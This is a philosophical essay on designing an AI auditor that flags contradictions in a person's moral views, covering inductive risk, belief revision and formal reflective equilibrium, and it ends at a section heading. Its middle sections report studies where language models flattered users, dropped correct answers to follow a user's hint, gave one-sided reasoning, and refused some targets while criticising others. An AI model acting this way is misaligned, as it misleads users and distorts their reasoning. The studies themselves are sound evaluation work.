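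Developers often judge a detector by its F1 score, which gives misses and false flags equal weight. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, raised F1 by up to 0.60 by having models consider an argument's counterarguments, explanations and goals. In the table, the high threshold has the best F1 score, at 0.61, compared with 0.48 for the middle threshold and 0.26 for the low one. Anyone who tunes an auditor by F1 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that neither error is worse than the other.

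### Which error is worse

Richard Rudner argued in a 1953 paper that scientists can't avoid this question either. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

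Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. An auditor could likewise tell her there is a 40% chance that two of her commitments conflict. This helps with a pair she is already looking at, but it doesn't settle which of the 190 pairs to show her. Rudner had also anticipated the reply. A scientist who reports 40% has accepted that 40% is the right figure, and her evidence for that figure could also be better.

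Heather Douglas found similar choices earlier in the research process. In a 2000 paper, she described how pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a dioxin study and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting a borderline slide as cancer risks a false alarm, while leaving it out risks missing a danger. An auditor also decides borderline cases, such as whether twenty minutes in a bullring is "serious suffering", before it calculates a probability.

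People will also disagree, for moral reasons, about how much harm each error does. A false flag may waste her evening or make her give up a true belief. If the auditor misses the conflict about meat, the effect on animals depends on how she would have resolved it. Someone who cares a lot about animals could argue that the miss harmed them if she would have given up D, but if she would have given up A, the miss left them better off. To take the animals into account, the developer has to guess which one she would give up and judge which choice is better.

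Douglas argued in a 2009 book that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but shouldn't count as evidence themselves. On this view, a developer may set a high threshold for flagging contradictions because false accusations hurt people, but may not set a higher one for opinions the developer shares. This rule is hard to enforce because the harm from a false flag varies by topic. A false flag about abortion could upset someone who has had an abortion far more than a false flag about mussels would. A developer would therefore have a legitimate reason to make the auditor more cautious about abortion, but the auditor would then miss more contradictions in people's views on it.

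### Meat first or bullfight first

Even if every problem it flags is real, the auditor has to choose which one to raise first. Suppose it starts with the bullfight and tells her that A, E and F can't all be true. She has never been to a bullfight and has no plans to go, so she drops E. Having used A to condemn something, she now holds A more firmly. When the auditor then raises the conflict among A, B, C and D, she feels she can't go back on A, so she drops D and ends up believing that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong.

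Now suppose the auditor starts with meat. She eats it most days and isn't ready to think that's wrong, so she decides A was too strict and drops it. Without A, her statements about bullfighting no longer conflict, so the auditor has nothing more to raise. She ends up believing that eating meat and buying the bullfight ticket are both fine.

Both auditors reported only true things and left her with a consistent view, and neither recommended anything. She might not behave this way, but it's plausible, since experiments have found that the order in which people consider cases affects their moral judgments.

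It is hard to find a rule for ordering the conflicts that doesn't influence the outcome, even among rules that someone could defend without mentioning animals. If the auditor starts with the smallest conflict, it starts with the bullfight, which involves three statements instead of four. This rule looks purely logical, and it can be justified because conflicts between fewer statements are more serious. If the auditor starts with whatever affects her life most, it starts with meat. If it goes through her list from the top, it also starts with meat, but only because she happened to mention it first.

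### How steady the flags are

If a model flags a problem when a user describes it one way but not another, the wording partly determines which problems she hears about. Researchers have mostly tested this with verdicts about blame, not with flagging errors in logic, so the results apply only indirectly to an auditor.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a separate model rewrite each one without changing the underlying conflict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without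 the forum's usual language, changed 24.3%.

The instructions mattered as much or more. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt, which a model gets before a conversation starts, changed 22.5%. When the models had to choose a verdict, they blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they got the story with no instructions, they did so in only 9.2%, and mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. The size of this drop is uncertain, because a classifier inferred the verdicts from free text, and two people doing the same task agreed on only 66% of them. Still, an auditor will probably raise far fewer problems in a friendly chat than through a form.

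These models are old now, and newer ones may be steadier. Models that reasoned at length before answering weren't much better, though, and their verdicts changed in 19.4% of cases across the different instructions. Small models can also react to morally irrelevant details. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Qwen3-4B blamed the narrator with an average probability of 48.5%, which dropped to between 12% and 23% when the story included irrelevant material. GPT-4.1's probability barely changed, from 6.1% to between 5.4% and 5.7%.

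An auditor can use this instability to decide which conflicts to raise. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts were most likely to change in cases where a model was already inconsistent. So an auditor could check each possible conflict several times, rewording it each time, and raise only those that come up in every check. This would remove many false flags, but also real conflicts in the ambiguous cases where she might most want help.

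### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, matters more for an auditor than for most tools, because each problem an auditor raises is a small disagreement with the user. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models about 3,000 questions with right answers and about 3,000 without, including 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. They then repeated the questions with a hint, such as "I think the answer might be" followed by an option the model hadn't chosen. The models followed the hint markedly more often on the questions without right answers. They followed it even more often when it was attributed to "a Stanford professor".

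Whether an argument is valid has a right answer, which should help an auditor, but models also gave in on questions with right answers. After first answering correctly, o3-mini switched to a user's wrong suggestion 5.5% of the time when it answered directly and 1.3% when it reasoned first. For the professor's suggestion, the figures were 21.8% and 11.6%. Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it raised the rate for users' suggestions from 8.1% to 17.2%. When a model gave in on a subjective question, it tended to list the advantages of the user's option in its reasoning and leave out the drawbacks. A person reading that explanation would get a one-sided case for what she already thought and see no error in it.

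*Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models given arguments for or against a claim moved towards the side those arguments supported, and suggests that this may make them worse at pointing out inconsistencies in what a user writes. This is relevant to auditing, where the arguments come from the person whose views the model is examining.

Training a model to give steadier verdicts doesn't necessarily improve its moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, by having it compare its own moral arguments and rewarding the better ones. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on hard dilemmas in 6.6% of pairs, down from 14.3%. But it still took the narrator's side, whichever party told the story, in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It also accepted users' framing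 slightly more often and got slightly worse at picking the moral of a fable. Two people in a dispute could each describe it to such a model and each be told that the other was wrong.

Models don't always flatter. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test, adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made models blame the narrator slightly more often, by 1.9 percentage points. One narrator, who had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, originally ended by asking whether he was at fault. When the "I don't think" sentence replaced that question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Someone who defends her views confidently might therefore get more flags than someone who holds the same views but sounds unsure.

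### The same flaw on both sides

AI laboratories have tested whether models treat political opponents alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) reported results for 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair approached one topic from opposing sides, such as two persuasive essays about healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. GPT-5 also graded a sample of the pairs, and its grades matched Sonnet 4.5's on 92% of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

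*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test and found much lower scores. Models were asked to praise and criticise paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and a judge looked for 38 techniques of slanted writing, including uneven scepticism. Frontier models scored between 25.2% and 47.4% for consistent treatment, with GPT-5.5 at 38.0%. One model wrote a long list of harms when asked to attack Christianity, but when asked to attack Islam it refused and offered to criticise specific doctrines and movements. Phan and colleagues point out that each such choice can be defended by itself and that the pattern shows up only in aggregate. The same is true of the problems an AI auditor flags. A user sees only her own flags, so she can't tell whether someone with opposite views would have got the same ones.

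Both tests are weak for this purpose because they pair topics rather than arguments. The usual case for gun control and the usual case against it may contain different numbers of mistakes, in which case a fair auditor would treat them differently. Both tests also measure how well a model helps with a request, while an auditor has to find fault. One character trait Anthropic listed as part of Claude's training was that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". That may be good in a general assistant, but it is nearly the opposite of an auditor's job. An auditor that never raised a problem with anyone's argument would also look perfectly even-handed. Phan and colleagues guard against this with a second score for helpfulness.

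OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also varied the user's tone, using about 500 questions that ranged from neutral to furious on both political sides. The models stayed close to objective on calm questions but showed moderate bias on angry ones, especially angry liberal ones. When biased, they typically gave opinions as their own, covered only one side or amplified the user's language. An AI auditor may therefore be least reliable when people are upset, which is when many will want to use it.

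A direct test of whether an auditor is even-handed would put the same flaw into arguments for opposite conclusions. One argument could be "If buying meat is wrong, many thoughtful people refuse to buy it. Many thoughtful people do refuse. So buying meat is wrong." The other could be "If buying meat is fine, most people buy it. Most people do buy it. So buying meat is fine." Both affirm the consequent, and an even-handed auditor would flag them equally often. It should also not flag a matching pair of valid arguments.

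The closest existing tests vary whether a conclusion is believable, not whether it is left-wing or right-wing. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) used 1,280 valid and invalid syllogisms with true or false conclusions. Models, like people, more often call an argument valid when its conclusion seems believable to them. This is called the content effect. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that researchers have traced part of it to particular components inside a model. If a model treats "buying meat is wrong" as more believable than "buying meat is fine", it will probably miss flaws more often in arguments for the first claim. A 2026 competition scored systems on accuracy and content effect. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the content effect score as the average of two accuracy gaps, one between valid and invalid arguments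 and one between plausible and implausible ones. Researchers could use the same method with moral conclusions.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that most models couldn't reliably rate strong arguments above weak ones. Even when the arguments stayed the same, most models' ratings of the two sides varied widely.

An auditor can also flag some people more than others because of how they talk. *ParlAI Vote* (2025) tested models that predicted how members of the European Parliament would vote from their speeches. Accuracy dropped most for right-wing and far-right groups. The models treated phrases such as "national sovereignty" as a sign of a vote against, and often read hostile criticism from those groups as a wish to improve the proposal. An auditor that misreads one side's speeches this way would attribute commitments to those speakers that they don't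 have, then find contradictions among them. Auditors may also miss claims that are only implied. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), 43 of 51 moral demands that models overlooked were implicit. An auditor may therefore check the claim of a person who says "nobody should wear fur" but miss the same claim when someone only sighs "imagine wearing that".

### Four possible remedies

**Flagging everything.** If the auditor showed her every possible conflict, she would have to read 190 entries to find five real ones. She would probably stop after the first page, so the order of the list would still determine which conflicts she saw. Showing everything works better when the list is short and accurate. If the auditor were sure of both conflicts in A to F, it could show them side by side before she changed anything, so she could see that A appears in both. This would be fairer than showing either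 conflict first, although it would also make A look like the obvious thing to give up.

It makes sense to let her set the threshold, since she has to deal with most of the errors and can decide which kind she minds more. She would need to see something like the table above, because she couldn't judge the trade-off from a label like "sensitivity: medium". Most people will keep the default, so the developer will still be choosing for them. If she could set the threshold by topic, she could make the checker stricter on her brother's favourite subjects and more lenient on meat. Settings for political leaning would be worse. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving models a left-leaning or right-leaning persona polarised which messages they endorsed. A single threshold for all topics, which she sets before she sees any results, avoids most of these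 problems.

The auditor could **randomise the order** in which it raises problems. Tossing a coin to decide whether to raise meat or the bullfight first would be fair to the population, because it wouldn't push people in one direction on average. But each person would still get only one order, so the auditor would influence her just as much, and two people with identical views could end up disagreeing about meat because of the coin.

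Order can also affect the model's own checks, and running each check in both orders is a better solution than flipping a coin. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had their judge compare each pair of arguments in both orders and counted a changed preference as a tie. An auditor could do the same and raise nothing when its preference changes with the order. In their test on 15,000 pairs of arguments, the small model left 33.5% of pairs undecided and a larger one left 10.7%. The decisions they did reach matched human ratings about equally often, 78.5% of the time for the small model and 80.4% for the larger one. So the main benefit of a larger model for an auditor is fewer undecided cases.

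Publishing flag rates by moral position would reveal patterns that no single user can see, but the raw rates are easy to misread. Suppose a checker catches 90% of conflicts between pairs of commitments and wrongly flags 5% of the pairs that don't conflict. Someone with twenty commitments and ten real conflicts among them would get about 18 flags, half of them right. Someone with twenty commitments and five real conflicts would get about 14, a third of them right. The checker applies the same standard to both people, but the first gets more flags. If the developer adjusted it until groups with different moral positions got the same number of flags, it would have to treat the same fault differently depending on who held the view.

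Error rates would be more informative than flag rates. A developer could measure them by planting known faults in otherwise consistent views from across the moral spectrum, then publishing how many faults the auditor missed and how many it reported that weren't there, for each position. The test should also separate the effect of a user's opinions from the effect of her identity, as *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) does by telling models a user's political type, her opinion or both. The auditor should raise the same flags for the same twenty commitments whether or not she mentions that she votes conservative.

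Publishing bad results could make an AI less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who had read that ChatGPT may be politically biased were less persuaded by a conversation with it, though there was little sign that they disengaged from it. This would be a serious loss for an adviser but less serious for an auditor, because users can check an auditor's proofs for themselves, although they can't check whether it has left anything out.

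## Deciding what to give up

Suppose the auditor has raised both conflicts and the person agrees that they are real. A, B, C and D can't all be true, and neither can A, E and F, so she has to give up at least one statement. The proofs don't show which, because they would be the same whichever statement was false.

### Seven repairs or twelve

A repair removes just enough commitments to make the whole view consistent. A belongs to both conflicts, so she can repair everything by giving up A. If she keeps A, she has to give up one of B, C and D and also one of E and F. That makes seven repairs:

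| She gives up | Where that leaves her |
|---|---|
| A | Neither purchase is wrong, although both pay for serious suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure. |
| D and E | Both purchases are wrong. |
| D and F | Buying the meat is wrong. The bullfight ticket isn't, because she has changed her mind about what it pays for. |
| B and E | The ticket is wrong. Buying the meat isn't, because she no longer thinks it pays for serious suffering. |
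| C and E | The ticket is wrong. Buying the meat isn't, because she no longer thinks people do it for a minor pleasure. |
| B and F | Neither is wrong, because she has changed her mind about farms and about bullfights. |
| C and F | Neither is wrong, because she has changed her mind about why people buy meat and about bullfights. |

An obvious rule is to change as little as possible, which W. V. Quine called the maxim of minimum mutilation. Six of the repairs make her give up two statements and one makes her give up only A, so the rule favors giving up A. But A is the only one of the six statements that protects animals, so an auditor that followed the rule would tell anyone with this view that she can go on buying burgers and bullfight tickets.

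The result also depends on how the auditor wrote her view down. Suppose it had recorded A as two principles:

- (A1) It is wrong to pay for serious animal suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure in food.
- (A2) It is wrong to pay for serious animal suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure in entertainment.

Together, these cover both of her purchases, as A did. But the conflicts are now {A1, B, C, D} and {A2, E, F}, which have no member in common. She has to give up one statement from each, so there are twelve possible repairs, all of which remove two statements. Giving up A1 and A2 no longer removes fewer statements than giving up D and E, so the rule doesn't determine which pair to give up.

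The auditor could also have recorded D and E as one statement, "neither buying factory-farmed meat nor buying a bullfight ticket is wrong." She would then have four possible repairs, two of which would each remove only one statement, so the rule would rank giving up A and giving up the new statement equally. If the auditor had listed beef, pork, chicken and lamb separately, giving up her verdicts on meat and bullfights would remove five statements, and giving up A would look like a much smaller change. All these lists describe the same opinions, and beliefs have no natural unit that would make one list the right one to count.

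A coarse list can also leave out options. She might think that A is right about bullfights but too strict about food. On the longer list, she can express this by giving up A1 and E. On the original list, she can only keep all of A or give it all up, so an auditor that offered her the seven repairs would omit this option.

Counting also ignores differences between kinds of statements. B is a claim about farms, so she should give it up only if she finds evidence that the farms are kinder than she thought, not because she wants to keep eating bacon. If she leaves B, C and F alone, only two of the seven repairs remain. She can give up A, or she can give up both D and E. An auditor could fairly point this out, since the advice is about evidence and not about animals. But C and F also call the pleasure "minor", which is partly a value judgment, so a man who thinks the Sunday roast is one of the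 great goods of family life can reject C without ignoring any evidence.

### Ranking what to keep

Belief revision theory studies how a rational person should change her beliefs when they conflict. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson founded it in a 1985 paper. In their theory, a person's beliefs include everything that follows from them. She can add a belief, give one up, or revise, which means giving up whatever contradicts a new belief and then adding it.

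Say she starts with A, B and C, and therefore believes that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. Then her uncle convinces her of D. She can't just drop that conclusion about meat, because A, B and C still imply it. So she looks at the largest subsets of her old beliefs that don't imply it. Some of these lack A, some lack B and some lack C.

If she keeps only what all these parts have in common and then adds D, she is left with only D and its consequences, and loses even unrelated beliefs such as her own address. If she keeps just one part and adds D, she ends up with an opinion about everything. For example, she used to believe both "buying the meat is wrong or it is raining in Lima" and "buying the meat is wrong or it is not raining in Lima", simply because she believed the first half of each. Together these imply that buying the meat is wrong, so she can't keep both, and each of the largest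 parts keeps one. When she adds D, the one she kept implies either that it is raining in Lima or that it is not, though she has no evidence about the weather there.

She needs something between these extremes, so she has to select the parts most worth keeping. Gärdenfors and Makinson later described this selection in terms of *entrenchment*, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant she is to lose them. When one of two beliefs has to go, she gives up the less entrenched one. One of their conditions on the ranking is that if one belief implies another, the implied belief must be at least as entrenched, since she can't give it up and keep the belief that implies it. So A can't be more entrenched than A1. But none of the conditions determines whether A ranks above D. A utilitarian who trusts general principles might put A at the top, while Jonathan Dancy, who doubts that morality depends on principles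 at all, would presumably put it near the bottom.

The 1985 theory also assumes that she starts out consistent. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the consequences of A to F would include every statement, and her view would be indistinguishable from any other inconsistent view. Later logicians, notably Sven Ove Hansson, worked with "belief bases", which are finite lists of the statements a person holds directly. These suit an auditor much better, but the results depend on how someone wrote the list, as they did when A became A1 and A2.

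Once she has ranked her statements, the rest is mechanical. The auditor starts at the top and keeps each statement unless it conflicts with the ones it has kept so far:

| Her ranking, firmest first | She gives up |
|---|---|
| A, B, F, C, D, E | D and E |
| D, A, B, F, C, E | C and E |
| B, C, F, D, E, A | A |

In the middle row, she keeps her principle and continues to eat meat by deciding that meat is more than a minor pleasure. What she gives up depends on how she ranks her commitments, and she has to rank them herself.

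### Scoring a whole view

Reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and judgments to each other, doesn't need a fixed ranking. But descriptions of it are usually too vague for a computer to follow. Beisbart, Betz and Brun's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021) turned it into a procedure that a computer can run.

The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences on a topic, their negations, and a list of which sentences imply which. A person's state has two parts. Her commitments are the sentences she accepts, and they may conflict in ways that she hasn't noticed. Her theory is a set of principles that is meant to account for the commitments, and it has to be consistent. The model scores each state on three measures, which run from 0 to 1:

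- **Account** is how well the theory's consequences match her commitments. The penalty is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which she has no view.
- **Systematicity** is how much the theory implies from how few principles. It equals 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences the theory implies)², where the principles count among the sentences.
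- **Faithfulness** is how close she has stayed to her starting commitments. The penalty is 1 for each one that she has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

For account and faithfulness, the program adds up the penalties, divides by the size of the pool (not counting negations), squares the result and subtracts it from 1. Squaring makes the first failure cheap and later ones increasingly expensive. The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

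Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

The program then alternates between two steps. It holds her commitments fixed and finds the highest-scoring theory, then holds that theory fixed and finds the highest-scoring commitments. It stops when neither step changes anything. It must eventually stop, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many states.

Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) illustrates the model with a four-sentence trolley problem, and the same structure works with animals. Suppose our person begins by judging that it is wrong to buy a ticket to a dogfight, wrong to buy one to a cockfight, and not wrong to buy one to a bullfight (E). The fourth sentence in the pool is A. If we assume that all three tickets pay for serious suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure, A implies her first two judgments and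 contradicts the third, E.

Freivogel's weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. In the first step, the program could choose A as her theory. A contradicts one of her judgments (a penalty of 1) and adds a sentence she had no view on, A itself (a penalty of 0.3), so its account is 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894, and its systematicity is 1. The program could also use her three judgments as the theory. Account would then be 0.994, but systematicity would be only 0.75 because the theory would have three principles. The weighted scores are 0.842 for A and 0.809 for the three judgments, so the program chooses A. In the second step, she reverses her judgment about bullfights, because the better match with A raises the score more than the lost faithfulness lowers it. In Freivogel's trolley version, the principle is also adopted and the awkward judgment reversed.

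Other weights give other endings. The last three columns show the overall score under three sets of weights, in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness:

| Where she ends up | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts A and decides that the bullfight ticket is wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | **0.994** | 0.969 | 0.975 |
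| She keeps all three judgments and rejects A | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | **0.988** | 0.925 |
| She accepts A and still thinks the bullfight ticket is fine | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 | 0.972 | **0.981** |

In the last column, the best-scoring state contains a contradiction. Beisbart and colleagues wouldn't call it an equilibrium, because they also require her theory and commitments to be consistent with each other. They leave open how to set the weights. The method might require particular values, the values might depend on the topic, or each person might choose her own. They see a drawback in the last option, because the method would then give little specific advice and might seem arbitrary.

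For A to F, the formulas with Freivogel's weights give a score of 0.901 for giving up D and E and 0.842 for giving up A, which is the opposite of what the "fewest changes" rule recommends. Keeping A scores better because A, B, C and F together imply two further verdicts, while B, C, D, E and F imply only that A is false. But she scores higher still, at 0.940, if her theory is A alone and she gives up four of her six commitments. A theory with one principle gets the maximum score for systematicity even if it implies nothing beyond itself. Freivogel and Cacean acknowledge this flaw in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), and in its *Summary* they discuss alternative measures, none of which meets all their criteria.

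They also tested four variants of the model on pools of 12 to 18 sentences. In all four, a satisfactorily high share of runs ended consistently, even among runs that started with a contradiction. The results were good in every variant when account had more weight than faithfulness. In the two variants that don't square the penalties, the outcome changes abruptly depending on which of the two has more weight. If account does, the theory in the best-scoring states always matches the commitments exactly, and if faithfulness does, those states always keep every starting commitment. Someone who began with A to F would then keep all six, along with the contradictions among them.

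Freivogel and Cacean draw no general conclusion about which variant is best, because the results depended so much on the set-up. The original method also scales badly. For a published reconstruction of one article on trolley cases, which has 25 sentences, it would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at every other step. Variants that change one sentence at a time are much faster, but they can miss improvements that require changing several sentences at once.

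### Why people who start apart stay apart

Two people with different views may still disagree after both work through their inconsistencies. Freivogel tested this with 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences, each with two random starting points. In 2,444 cases, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, a best-scoring state in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. The two starting points led to the same equilibrium in 648 of these cases, or 27%. With weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, which favour faithfulness much more, the share was 15%.

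The process did bring people somewhat closer. Only 7% of the pairs of starting points were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both sets of commitments without contradiction, compared with 31% of the pairs of endings. Seven sentences allow 2,186 starting points, but a typical set of arguments had only 22 equilibria where people could end up. Still, in every set of arguments that Freivogel examined this way, each sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another. So whether a person ends up accepting D can depend on where they started, whatever the content of D.

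Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that people can diverge even from the same starting point. In their simulation, people consider one case at a time. A principle consists of a central example and a tolerance, which is how far another case may differ from the example and still count. For instance, someone might condemn dogfights and anything that shares at least three of a dogfight's four main features. When an intuition about a new case conflicts with the principle, the person can ignore the intuition, change the central example or the tolerance, or postpone the case.

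Any of these responses is legitimate. Two sisters might both accept A and both feel that bullfights are fine. One decides that her feeling is just nostalgia for a holiday in Seville and ignores it. The other narrows A to exclude old traditions. They now hold different principles, so their views may diverge further when they consider foie gras.

Groups of ten simulated people who started with different principles reached close to ten different equilibria on average. When all ten started with the same principle, they still tended to diverge, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each clash was another chance to choose differently. Agreement was common only when they shared nearly everything, including the order in which they considered the cases and their usual way of handling a clash. People who usually adjusted their tolerance agreed more often than those who usually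 changed their central example, but some of them ended up with a principle so narrow that it covered no cases.

These simulated people never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that talking would help them agree a lot more. An auditor might also lead people to agree, if it showed everyone the same cases in the same order and suggested the same way to resolve each conflict. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that they were right, because the auditor's design would explain it.

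### Coherent and wrong

A view can be consistent and well organised and still be terrible. Hare's fanatic, the Nazi who would apply his principles even to himself, may have no contradictions in his view, and he could do very well on account, systematicity and faithfulness.

Making a view more consistent can also make it worse. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that Jim is somebody's property and that stealing is wrong. His sympathy for Jim fits worst with the rest of his view. Beisbart and colleagues describe a test case in which three of four starting commitments followed from a single principle and the fourth contradicted one of them. The program dropped the fourth. They present this as a sensible result, and often it would be, but the same reasoning could lead Huck to give up his sympathy and return Jim to slavery.

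Critics of reflective equilibrium have made this kind of objection since the 1970s. Hare and Peter Singer pointed out that prejudice and religious upbringing shape many of our moral intuitions, and Richard Brandt complained that the method seemed to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, answer that no method can turn arbitrary starting beliefs into sensible ones, and that a person can be justified in believing something false. We can reasonably expect the method to help her find and correct beliefs that are unjustified given everything else she has to go on.

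They think wide reflective equilibrium can do this because it brings in background theories. A gambler may believe that after five heads a coin is due for tails, and this rule may fit all his judgments about coins. But if he has good reason to accept probability theory, he has to give up the rule. A theory about where moral judgments come from could work in a similar way. Our person has eaten meat since infancy and would find it inconvenient to stop, which is some reason to trust D less. But she may have got A from a film about a talking pig, so an auditor that asked only about the origins of D would be biased.

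Background theories can also be bad. A racist may support his moral views with racist biology that fits them perfectly. Beisbart and Brun require background theories to have their own justification, but that justification also comes from reflective equilibrium, so the same worry can arise again.

This is partly why Beisbart and Brun don't think coherence is enough. Following Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin, they hold that some commitments must already be somewhat credible before anyone considers how well they fit together. If two strangers independently report the same number plate, their agreement makes both reports more believable, but only because each of them probably saw the car. If both had made up their answers, their agreement would be no evidence of the real number. Beisbart and Brun don't say which moral commitments have this independent credibility, because they think more specific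 theories of intuition, memory and so on should settle that.

Singer and Jeff McMahan rely more on foundations. Singer used evolutionary psychology and neuroscience to cast doubt on many common intuitions, but treated some basic moral principles as "rational intuitions" that we can trust. He would presumably be much more suspicious of D than of A. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium, McMahan also treats intuitive moral judgments as foundations, although they remain open to revision. If so, a strong intuition about a particular case can count as evidence even if it fits badly with everything else, which would help Huck somewhat.

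An auditor could use either Singer's approach or McMahan's to decide what to keep, but many of its users would reject one or the other. If it uses neither, it can offer very little criticism of a consistent fanatic's views. It can still list his factual claims for somebody to check, which is worth doing because views like his usually depend on false claims.

The simulations bear more directly on the separate charge that the method is too conservative. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel compared the formal model with two low-effort procedures across 11,250 set-ups. One procedure reduced the starting commitments to as few principles as possible. The other left them alone if they were consistent and otherwise gave up one at random. The model beat these procedures for some weights but not for others, and it did best when account and systematicity had high weights. So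 the method doesn't have to leave people's views as they were. But the comparison measured how far views moved and how tidy they became, which doesn't show whether the method would correct a fanatic, whose view is already tidy.

### Three ways to offer a repair

The simplest design lists every repair, as the table of seven above does. She can see all her options, including ones that neither she nor the developer likes. But if she had ten separate conflicts of three statements each, the list would have 3¹⁰ repairs, or 59,049. The auditor could instead show her the ten conflicts and let her choose within each one, as long as it marks any statement that, like A, appears in more than one conflict.

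Sorting the repairs by the number of changes puts A at the top. It would be better to group them by what she would end up believing. Of the seven, three leave her thinking that neither purchase is wrong, two that only the ticket is wrong, one that only the meat is wrong, and one that both are wrong. She would still need to know that these counts depend on how the auditor wrote the list and don't indicate which view is more likely to be true.

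Asking for a ranking avoids the long list, because any strict ranking of the six statements leads to exactly one repair. But people don't usually have such a ranking ready, and if she makes one up, the wording of the list will influence the result. Of the 720 possible rankings of A to F, 300 lead to giving up A alone and only 70 lead to each of the other repairs, so if she ranked the statements at random, she would give up A about 42% of the time. If the auditor had recorded A1 and A2 instead of A, she would give up both only about 8% of the time.

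The auditor should also ask her to rank statements by how sure she is that they are true, not by how much she would hate to lose them, because only her confidence is a reason to think a statement is true. She may otherwise put D first because she can't imagine giving up burgers, even if she isn't sure that buying them is fine. A full ranking is tedious, since fifty commitments would take at least 215 comparisons in the worst case. But she only needs to rank statements that conflict, and for A to F the auditor could ask which statement in each conflict she is least sure of. If she answers A for meat and E for the bullfight, it should tell her that giving up A already resolves both conflicts, so that she doesn't give up E unnecessarily.

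Proposing a single repair is the quickest design but the hardest to defend. Under the "fewest changes" rule, the proposal is to give up A. Under the formal model's score, with Freivogel's weights, giving up D and E ranks above that. A developer who picks one of these formulas in effect chooses what the auditor will say about meat, perhaps without thinking about animals, and many users will probably accept its first suggestion. An auditor that proposes a single repair is therefore acting as an adviser. It could instead say, "If you are surer of A, B, C and F than of D and E, then D and E should go." This is still a proposal, but it depends on a judgment the user can make for herself.

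A sensible auditor could combine parts of these designs. It could show both conflicts together, mark the factual claims, ask what she is least sure of, and tell her what she would then believe about each purchase before she confirms anything. It should also let her leave a conflict unresolved, and keep a record of what she gave up and why. Unlike Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated people, who never reopen a case once they have accepted or rejected it, a real person could use the record to put A back if she later decided that giving it up was a mistake.

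## What checking does to people's moral views

An auditor is only useful if people respond sensibly when they see a conflict in their views. Psychologists have some evidence that people revise their moral beliefs when those beliefs conflict. They also have evidence that people invent reasons for views they never held, and that the order of the questions can determine which belief changes. There is much less evidence about what happens when an AI system points out a conflict and leaves the person to resolve it.

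### When a case conflicts with a principle

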